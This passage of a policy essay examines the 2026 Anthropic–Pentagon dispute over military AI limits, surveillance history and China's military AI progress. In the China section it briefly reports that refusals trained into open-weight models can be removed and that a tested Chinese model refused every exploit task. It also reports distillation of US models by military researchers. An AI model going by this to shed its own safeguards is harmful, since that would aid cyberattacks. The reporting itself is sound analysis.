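Michael also argues that it is undemocratic for Anthropic to limit military use of its models. In February he said that the Pentagon would not let a supplier "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who permits a bad use of force, but not Amodei. Michael said he still wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications", and that existing laws on surveillance and Pentagon rules on autonomy were enough. He often compares Claude to an aircraft, since Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the Pentagon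 where it can fly the planes it has bought.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its chief legal officer said that operational control "can’t rest with a private permission structure" (O’Neill, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, 2026). Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, argues in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) that Anthropic's prohibitions are so vague that whoever interprets them gains power over the Pentagon, and could gain the same power over contractors such as Palantir. After the California ruling, Thayer wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He considers a supplier's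 power to withhold or alter a critical system a risk whatever its intentions, so he does not accuse Anthropic of planning sabotage. He agrees with the judge that invoking national security should not end judicial review.

Anthropic replies that it never wanted a veto, that the department makes military decisions, and that it has not objected to particular operations. The aircraft comparison also partly supports Anthropic. Boeing says how much weight a plane can carry, even though it does not choose the destination, and Amodei's worry about reliability in fully autonomous weapons is similar. But a pilot in an emergency can overload the plane and accept the risk, whereas Anthropic's term would have forbidden the use altogether. Michael is right that the term would have moved a decision from the buyer to the seller.

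A supplier's limit on military use gives it more power over the government when the government can't buy elsewhere. Thayer himself expected the dispute to end with the government using another AI system. When that is possible, the supplier is only refusing to sell one kind of service, as companies often do. When Claude was the only frontier model on classified systems, the same limit came much closer to a veto. The Pentagon has since moved most of that work to other suppliers, which weakens the argument. A commentator for Fox News goes further and wants the government to own its core military algorithms, as it owned the atomic bomb, because "China isn’t hesitating". Ownership would remove the supplier's veto, but a government laboratory would have to keep up with the leading American AI companies, which Michael says are together investing a trillion dollars over the next several years.

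The argument about accountability doesn't apply to limits that Congress enacts. Michael objects to rules "above and beyond" the statutes, and Thayer says that worries about mass surveillance belong in Congress. The argument also has little to do with China. If a company should not decide how the armed forces use their tools, that would be true even if the PLA had no AI.

### A two-by-two game

The claim that restraint is a mistake when a rival will not join in does depend on China, and simple game theory can state it exactly. Suppose the United States and China each have a limit on some military use of AI, and each must decide whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. A country that keeps its limit gains 2 points, because the limit prevents accidents and abuses. If only one country drops its limit, it gains a military advantage worth 5 points and the other country loses 5.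 If both drop their limits, the advantages cancel out. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Each cell of the table gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| A limit with a large military cost | China keeps it | China drops it |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps it | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| United States drops it | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

The strongest form of the hawks' argument is that the United States does better by dropping its limit whatever China does. If China keeps its limit, the United States gets 2 by keeping its own and 5 by dropping it. If China drops its limit, the United States gets −3 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping it. Dropping the limit is better by 3 points in both cases, so the argument is correct given these payoffs. Game theorists call such a choice dominant.

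China faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 0 each when they could have had 2. Anyone who accepts the argument for dropping the limit therefore also has a reason to want an agreement that both sides can verify, if one is possible.

In this example, a ban on mass domestic surveillance still has a value of 2 points, since it protects Americans from their own government. But the military advantage at stake falls from 5 points to 0.5, because reading Americans' location records does very little to help the Navy find a Chinese submarine.

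| A limit with a small military cost | China keeps it | China drops it |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps it | 2, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| United States drops it | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0 |

Now the United States does better by keeping the limit. It gets 2 instead of 0.5 if China keeps its own, and 1.5 instead of 0 if China does not. China's government may see no value in such a limit and drop it at once. That would change the Chinese numbers in the table but not the best American choice. The United States gains by dropping a limit only when the military advantage at stake is worth more than the limit, and a rival's refusal to join does not show which is worth more.

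The argument from rivalry has to address each limit separately, which an instruction to remove all of them does not do. A ban on autonomous weapons might belong in the first table. But if Amodei is right that current models are too unreliable for such weapons, dropping the ban could weaken the armed forces, and the advantage would be negative. That depends on how much the limits hinder the armed forces in practice. The hawks could also answer that half a point might decide a war in a very close race. If so, they should count it as more than half a point, and they would need to explain how domestic surveillance could have such an effect.

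### Foreign agents inside the country

The best argument available to supporters of fewer restrictions is that the rivalry extends into the United States. Chinese agents work there, and they may steal the designs of weapons or AI models, watch naval bases and prepare sabotage for the first days of a war. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper AFPI published in April 2026, describes the American lead as only "slight". If the lead is that small, a few successful thefts might erase it. A model that searched travel, payment and phone records for everyone near a laboratory might find an agent nobody yet suspects.

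This reply changes the payoffs but doesn't support the argument from rivalry, because catching spies benefits the United States whether or not China restrains surveillance of its own citizens. The benefit therefore belongs in both columns of the American row for dropping the limit. In the second table, keeping the limit was better by 1.5 points. If mass surveillance catches enough spies to be worth 1 point, keeping the limit is still better by half a point. If it is worth 2, the United States should drop the limit, even if China adopts a strict privacy law. The decision is then an ordinary trade-off between security and liberty, with Chinese espionage as one of the threats to weigh.

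The benefit of allowing mass surveillance is also smaller than the full value of catching spies. Investigators can already seek court orders against people they suspect of working for a foreign power, and a ban on mass surveillance would not change that. Under a ban, they would miss only the agents who could not be found without searching everybody. Such searches produce many false alarms. If there were 1,000 foreign agents in a population of 330 million, a model that correctly flagged 900 of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 330,000 innocent people. Only about one in 370 people flagged would be an agent. Investigators could shorten the list by searching only near sensitive sites or by using further models to check each name, but AI would then be examining the private lives of many thousands of people whom investigators had no real reason to suspect.

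The Pentagon has used this reply less than it could have. Michael told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance is "not our business" because the department is neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security, and he called Anthropic's worry a red herring. If the department does not want to do such work, a ban would restrict it very little. But he also complained that Anthropic would not let it "bulk-collect public information on people", and Pirate Wires reports that the department uses commercially obtained data to tune its AI and build better intelligence profiles. He may well have meant ordinary research on how people behave, not watching Americans in particular. In that case the two sides disagreed about which kinds of bulk analysis count as surveillance, and China's behaviour is irrelevant to that question.

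## The case that limits matter most under pressure

Many people who want to keep limits on military AI argue that a limit is worth most in a crisis, when officials are most likely to abuse a power and least likely to answer for it. The two-by-two game instead gives a limit the same value, 2 points, in peace and in crisis.

Supporters of limits argue that the United States competes with China partly to keep a system of government in which voters can remove their leaders and courts can overrule them, so a victory that wrecked this system would defeat part of the purpose. Leaders gain new powers most easily in an emergency, because delay looks dangerous, critics look disloyal and wartime secrecy hides the evidence. Until now, a leader who wanted to misuse those powers needed thousands of helpers, some of whom might refuse, resign or call a newspaper. AI could do much of their work. Supporters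 also argue that a power created in secret tends to outlast the emergency, because few people outside the government know it exists.

The point about purpose is weaker than it may seem, because Americans also compete with China to protect Taiwan, their trade and the lives of their own troops. Damage to the constitutional order has to be weighed against those aims and does not automatically rule out a new power. The other claims are about how governments behave, and history offers some evidence on them.

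### Fewer people to refuse an order

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026 during the talks with the Pentagon, Amodei writes that autocrats today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", and a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks leaders of democracies could also get around the safeguards against turning the armed forces on their own citizens, because AI needs so few people to operate it.

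The same applies to surveillance. Suppose an agency wanted to judge the loyalty of about 260 million American adults, and an analyst needed ten minutes to review each person's messages and movements. The job would keep more than 20,000 analysts busy for a year, and any of them could leak it. With a good enough model, a few dozen engineers might be enough. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supported Anthropic in the Washington appeals court. In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they write that AI can digest in moments what once took dozens of analysts weeks or months.

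Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, with AI companies such as his own further down the list. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He therefore rules out mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He treats autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy as harder cases because democracies may need both to defend themselves, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee them.

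There is good evidence that officials can restrain a government by refusing to cooperate. In March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that a secret surveillance programme was legal. President George W. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed part of it after several officials, including Comey and the FBI director, prepared to resign. In principle, soldiers also have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* explains that they learn to presume that orders are lawful and obey them, but also that the law prevails if the two conflict. An AI model has taken no oath, and the government may be able to retrain one that refuses.

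The duty is hard to act on, however. Maurer (2025) opens an article about a "duty to defy" with an old judicial statement that the law gives subordinate officers no right to review the president's decision. Officers rely on military lawyers to tell them which orders are unlawful, and in February 2025 Trump and Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. *Cuba Libre*, a Just Security article by former military lawyers, calls the firings an initial assault on the rule of law in the armed forces. A president is entitled to advisers he trusts, but the firings may make the new lawyers reluctant to call an order unlawful.

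Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. The Decoder reports that some accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the immigration authorities track migrants. ACLU and CDT also note reports that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on data that is collected under the main foreign intelligence surveillance law and includes many Americans' messages. These criticisms raise fair questions about where the company draws its line, but they don't affect whether AI reduces the number of people a leader needs.

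### The steel seizure case

The best-known American ruling against a president's emergency powers came during the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, less than eight weeks after the seizure. According to Justice Hugo Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government argued that Truman had found the seizure necessary "to avert a national catastrophe". Black wrote that only Congress could authorise it.

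Congress had considered giving presidents such a power over labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it. The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, did contain a procedure for taking private property, but the government told the Court that it was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. This supports the claim that leaders under pressure avoid legal limits even when a lawful route exists. The ruling led to a 53-day steelworkers' strike that hurt arms production, although American forces fought on until the armistice a year later.

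Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson had been attorney general under Franklin Roosevelt and had defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941. In his *Youngstown* concurrence, he wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". He divided cases into three categories according to what Congress had done. Judges have since cited this framework in dozens of cases, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*.

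| What Congress has done | The president's power | An AI order that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its maximum | Use a model to translate messages that a statute lets the agency collect |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | Run a model over location records bought from data brokers |
| Opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Have a model monitor domestic phone calls without the court orders that a statute requires |

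Suppose the president orders the Pentagon to run a model over the purchased location records of every phone in San Diego, to find Chinese agents watching the naval base. No statute mentions using AI in this way. The government's lawyers would argue that Congress had authorised the search through broad laws requiring agencies to catch spies. Opponents would argue that Congress had implicitly forbidden it by requiring court orders for similar information. George W. Bush's lawyers had a harder case after 2001, because a 1978 statute made its own procedures the exclusive way to wiretap for intelligence inside the country. They argued that Congress had also authorised wiretapping when it voted to authorise force against al-Qaeda.

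If neither side could show what Congress wanted, the San Diego order would stay in the twilight zone. Jackson thought such cases would probably depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on abstract theory, which would favour the president during a war with China. He also wrote that inaction by Congress may "enable, if not invite" a president to act alone. A failed bill against AI surveillance could help the government, which might tell a court that Congress had considered a ban and decided against it.

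Jackson drew another distinction that closely fits the Anthropic dispute. He would give a president the widest latitude over military force "turned against the outside world", but not over force turned inward against a lawful labour dispute. An order to let drones choose their own targets in the Taiwan Strait is directed outward. Congress could still limit such an order by statute, but a court would probably be reluctant to create limits itself. An order to search Americans' records is directed inward, where Jackson's reasoning gives a president much less latitude.

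*Youngstown* would be a weaker safeguard against AI surveillance than it was against the steel seizure. The steel companies knew at once that they had lost their mills, and they could afford good lawyers. A sailor's neighbour in San Diego would not know that a model had examined her movements, so she could not sue. The categories also determine only whether the president has the power to act. The search would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment even if Congress fully supported it.

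### Japanese American internment

The separation of powers offers little protection when every branch agrees. On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt gave the Army the power to remove anyone it chose from military areas. Congress then made it a crime to disobey the Army's orders, which would have put Roosevelt in the category where Jackson considered presidential power strongest. The Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, roughly two thirds of them American citizens, and the government held most of them in inland camps, some until 1946. The Census Bureau helped by supplying counts that showed which neighbourhoods they lived in.

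General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, could cite no acts of sabotage, but he wrote that their absence was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". By that reasoning, no evidence could have cleared the people he wanted to remove.

Fred Korematsu, a welder from California, refused to leave and was convicted. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three, accepting the Army's claim of military necessity. Justice Jackson dissented, warning that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can claim an urgent need. Naval intelligence had concluded that only a small minority of Japanese Americans posed any danger and that the authorities could deal with them individually, but the government's lawyers did not tell the Court. In 2011 the acting solicitor general, Neal Katyal, acknowledged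 that this had been wrong.

Congress later created a commission to investigate, which reported in 1983 that it had found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American or a resident Japanese citizen on the West Coast. Hawaii was much closer to the fighting and had about 158,000 people of Japanese descent, but the authorities there detained fewer than 2,000 of them. Hawaii was under martial law for most of the war, so everybody there lost some rights, but the Army evidently managed the danger without removing a whole population.

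The repudiation took decades. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and in 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each survivor, eventually paying about 82,000 people. In 2018, 74 years after the ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". The same opinion upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and in it the Court again deferred considerably to a president on national security.

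Internment is strong evidence that an emergency can lead courts and legislatures to accept a claim they would otherwise question. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's point about cooperation, since thousands of soldiers, clerks and guards did as the Army asked. The need for many helpers prevents an abuse only when enough of them consider it an abuse. The government carried out the removal in full public view, but secrecy still mattered because it kept the justices from seeing how weak the case for removal was.

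### Surveillance after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 Bush secretly authorised a National Security Agency (NSA) programme called StellarWind. The agency intercepted some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants, and collected records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk. These records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Each authorisation lasted only weeks, and Bush renewed the programme more than 40 times. The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. The government did not confirm the bulk collection of phone records until 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order for them.

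The ACLU and CDT argue that "all lawful uses", the clause the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic, is a poor safeguard because the executive often decides in secret what the law allows. Justice Department lawyers approved StellarWind in opinions that the public saw only years later. In 2006, the government got court approval to keep collecting phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government read "relevant" to include nearly every domestic call record, because a few might prove useful later. If Claude had existed in 2002, a contract with the Pentagon's clause would have let the NSA use it for StellarWind, at least as the government then understood the law.

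The brief is an advocate's account, and official reviewers reached a more mixed judgment of the programmes' value. Most of the findings below come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The FBI studied the StellarWind leads itself.

| Programme | What reviewers found | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| StellarWind leads, 2001–2004 | In an FBI sample, 1.2% of tips made a significant contribution | The remaining parts moved under court orders by 2007 |
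| Bulk phone records under Section 215 | The board knew of no threat to the country where they made a concrete difference to an investigation | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| The narrower phone records system that followed | About $100 million over four years; two reports with information the FBI lacked, one of which led to an investigation | The NSA suspended it in 2019, and its legal authority lapsed in 2020 |
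| Section 702, interception aimed at foreigners abroad | In about 30 cases it first revealed unknown terrorists or plots | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |

The NSA also stopped collecting internet records in bulk in 2011. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that its surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. When senators asked about the phone records, the clearest example was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. Two of the board's five members objected to its recommendation to end the phone programme. They thought the programme had some value because it could quickly show whether a foreign plot had contacts inside the United States, a benefit that is hard to measure by counting plots.

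Section 702 is evidence that emergency surveillance is sometimes useful. It grew out of the wiretapping part of StellarWind, and ACLU and CDT criticise it for collecting the messages of countless Americans in contact with nearly 300,000 foreign targets. They cite the board's 2014 report but leave out its finding that the programme was valuable. Congress has debated Section 702 in public several times and kept it, so secrecy no longer explains its survival.

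The NSA's collection of phone records fits the argument better. It lasted 14 years, 12 of them before the government officially confirmed it, and Congress ended it two years after the leak. Expiry dates did little good while the programme was secret, because the president who had started it also decided whether to renew it. They worked much better once it was public. Section 215 was about to expire in 2015, so members of Congress who wanted to keep any of it had to vote for a replacement.

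A better AI model might find the few useful leads that analysts missed among millions of records, which would make bulk collection more valuable than it was in 2014. The same model would also let the government learn far more about everyone else in the database. How far current law would allow this is a separate question. The record after 2001 gives little reason to accept an agency's own estimate of the benefit.

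### Former judges and officers

Several groups of former officials supported Anthropic in court in 2026. Most wrote about the government's power to punish a supplier and did not necessarily endorse Anthropic's two limits.

A group of 149 former federal and state judges argued that judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to their lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026). According to MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026), they accepted that courts should defer to the executive, but only on judgments about facts. The Pentagon may know more than a judge about whether someone could tamper with Claude, which is partly a question of fact. But judges routinely interpret statutes, and whether a contract dispute can make a company a "supply chain risk" depends on what the statute means.

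The distinction is useful, but a government can often present a legal question as a factual one by saying it has lost trust in somebody. The judges also conceded that nobody was forcing the Pentagon to hire Anthropic. Gold's *Former judges side with Anthropic* quotes them as saying that the company asked only that it "not be punished on its way out the door". Their argument would therefore protect a company that refuses a contract, but it would not give that company any say over how the Pentagon uses another supplier's model.

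Courts do not always enforce such limits in wartime. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend one of the designations during the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California judge later wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check".

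Twenty-two former military leaders argued that legal limits make the military stronger. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Newsday (2026), and Michael Hayden, a retired general who had led the CIA. Hayden had also run the NSA when StellarWind began, so this was not a group opposed to emergency powers on principle. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes their view that armed forces built on respect for the law are "weakened, not strengthened" when the government acts without a legal basis. In a later brief, former service secretaries added that the designation undermined public confidence that the law governs the armed forces, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

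They argue that the armed forces depend on recruits, allies, software companies and others who could choose not to help. They predicted that the designation would put partnerships with technology companies at risk. The evidence for that is thin so far, since several other companies signed AI contracts with the Pentagon in May. But a company that fears punishment may sign without mentioning its doubts about a model's reliability, and the Pentagon would not see that harm in its list of suppliers.

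A third group, former senior national security officials, focused on the government's motive. In the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), they call the designation a pretext and argue that the Constitution forbids the government to punish a company without a judicial process or to threaten such punishment to make it comply. If officials can use a law against sabotage to win a contract dispute, Congress will have reason to write the next emergency law more narrowly, even where the danger is real.

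### Powers that lapsed and wars that were lost

Supporters of fewer restrictions can answer that some emergency powers were necessary and did end. In April 1861 Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, along the railway to Washington while rebels threatened the capital. He acted without the approval of Congress, which came two years later. The right returned after the war, and in 1866 the Supreme Court ruled that the Army could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. During the Second World War the Office of Censorship employed thousands of people to open international mail. President Truman closed it within months of Japan's surrender.

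These cases show that emergency powers can lapse, but secret powers have a worse record. As wartime censorship ended in 1945, Army intelligence privately asked the telegraph companies to keep handing over international telegrams. The companies agreed, and the NSA later took over the arrangement, which lasted until 1975. By the end, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 messages a month. Openness doesn't guarantee that a power will end, either. The national emergency that Truman declared over Korea in 1950 remained in force until 1978 because it had no expiry date. A use of AI that Congress permitted openly for one year would be much less worrying than the same use under a secret legal opinion.

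Expiry also does not undo the harm people suffer in the meantime. Internment ended with the war, but by then its victims had lost years of their lives and many of their homes and businesses.

An objection that is harder to answer is that losing a war can also destroy a constitution. France surrendered to Germany in June 1940, and less than three weeks later its parliament voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, which ended the Third Republic. Lincoln asked in 1861 whether he should let "all the laws, but one" go unexecuted, and the government fall apart, rather than break that one. Even Jackson warned in a free speech case in 1949 that judges without practical wisdom could turn the Bill of Rights into "a suicide pact".

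Defeat in a war over Taiwan would be terrible, but it would probably not put Chinese troops in Washington, because the United States has nuclear weapons. Amodei cannot rely on that argument, because he doubts in his essay that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with much more powerful AI. He fears a worldwide dictatorship, which is why he wants to arm democracies. If he is right about the danger, a permanent ban on autonomous weapons could lead to the loss of the US constitution, which the ban was meant to protect. He asks for caution and outside oversight instead of a permanent ban, and his company objects to such weapons because they are unreliable now.

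The same reply does much less to justify mass domestic surveillance. To make that argument, the government would have to show that the country might lose the war unless it searched the records of people it had no reason to suspect. DeWitt believed something close to that about Japanese Americans in 1942, and American officials have also misjudged the strength of foreign rivals. The more a government relies on the danger of defeat to set aside a limit, the more it matters that someone outside the executive can check its estimate of that danger.

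## How strong China's military AI is

The case for fewer restrictions depends on the estimate that China is close enough in military AI for American limits to end the United States' advantage. Public evidence supports part of this estimate. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were trying to use AI in almost every kind of military work. Outsiders know much less about which AI systems the PLA has in service and how well they work.

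### "Intelligentized" warfare and Chinese companies

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation brought modern ships, aircraft and tanks, and informatisation connects them through sensors and data networks. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI analyses the data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), covers the idea. China expects "the next revolution in military affairs" to come when armed forces fully integrate AI and advanced computing, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

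The PLA's main theory of war is to paralyse an enemy by striking the parts that hold its forces together, such as communications, sensors and command posts. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain this theory in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). In a war over Taiwan, the PLA might leave most American warships alone and attack the few tanker aircraft, satellites and data links they rely on. Chinese planners want AI to find such weak points quickly in radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals.

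State-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to build this technology, so Beijing relies on military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for military purposes. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. Close to three quarters of these repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership. But eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most work were state firms and research institutes with long ties to the PLA.

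These companies competed for the contracts much as American ones do, so the notices are poor evidence that Beijing forces unwilling companies to help its armed forces. They can't rule it out, because a company under secret orders would not appear in a public tender. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that refused in public, as Anthropic did, could hardly expect a Chinese court to protect it.

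### What the PLA tries to buy

The *Wish List* covers an earlier stage of buying, when the PLA publishes a request and invites companies to propose a system. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, then read many of them, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

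One PLA request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to predict political unrest from news and social media, detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, and make or recognise deepfakes. The PLA also asked for systems to identify people by their faces or the way they walk. The researchers found a persistent emphasis on countering American strengths at sea and in space.

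Most of the budgets were small, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver. The PLA was probably running many cheap experiments and expecting a good number to fail. The researchers do not know which systems worked or entered service, and they saw no classified requests, so a list like this could overstate what the PLA has while missing its most advanced projects.

More recent PLA notices name particular models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a report in which two US House committees traced the PLA's interest in commercial language models to at least October 2024. In May 2026 the PLA sought comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on a military network with no internet connection. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where the model was to support "intelligent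 attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The PLA can do this without much help from the companies because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and anyone can download and run it. The developer then can't cut the PLA off or watch what it does, so it has no practical way to enforce a usage limit. Refusals trained into the model are not much of an obstacle either. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gave a leading Chinese open model ten tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, and the model refused none of them (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Anyone who runs an open model can also remove any refusals it has.

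American companies contribute to Chinese military AI involuntarily. Researchers can put thousands of questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers, a technique called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Reuters later reviewed more than 300 documents and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated as China tried to offset limits on its access to chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

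CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from three years of notices that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models. That seems right about what the PLA is trying to do. A request to install DeepSeek on a server is better evidence of adoption than a request for research, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the model, just as an American office can buy a chatbot licence that goes unused.

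### The gap in models

CAISI measures the gap by giving American and Chinese models the same tests in areas such as programming, mathematics, science and hacking. It combines the results using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to score school tests. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, so success on a hard task counts for more. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a Chinese model solves a task half the time, an American model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time.

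CAISI measures the gap in months by comparing the Chinese model's release date with that of the American model whose scores are closest. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. Britain's AI Security Institute also compares release dates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and so does Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability.

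| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
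| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On one set of contest problems in mathematics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5%. When the models had to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Easy tests hide the gap because both models score near the maximum. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure may understate the gap for the same reason, and it can't be converted into months of lag or military usefulness.

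Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, caused the biggest argument. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had written that China had caught up.

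Government testers found a much larger difference in hacking, which matters more to an army than web design. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The models were also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so the PLA could use it against small, poorly defended networks.

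A fair estimate for mid-2026 is that Chinese AI models are about six months behind American ones. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that American experts put the lag at six months or less. These comparisons mostly use released models, so they would miss a stronger model that a company in either country had not released.

A six-month gap may take China longer than six months to close. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the United States had what China has now from how long China will need to reach today's American level. If Chinese companies were six months behind and progressed at half the American pace, they would need a year to match today's best American models.

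Some of China's progress also depends on America's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer 2026, on the forum LessWrong) separates what China develops with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through smuggling, espionage and distillation. Distillation can quickly bring a follower close to the leader, but it is less useful for overtaking because it requires a better model to copy.

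### The gap in chips

China lags further behind in chips than in models. Experts quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* think it is probably years behind in making advanced chips. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Huawei put a Chinese-made chip of about that class into a phone in 2023.

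Another measure is total computing power, where more chips can partly make up for weaker ones. Huawei links 384 of its AI chips in a single system to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. Huawei's system uses far more electricity, but China builds power stations quickly, so this is a smaller problem than the shortage of chips.

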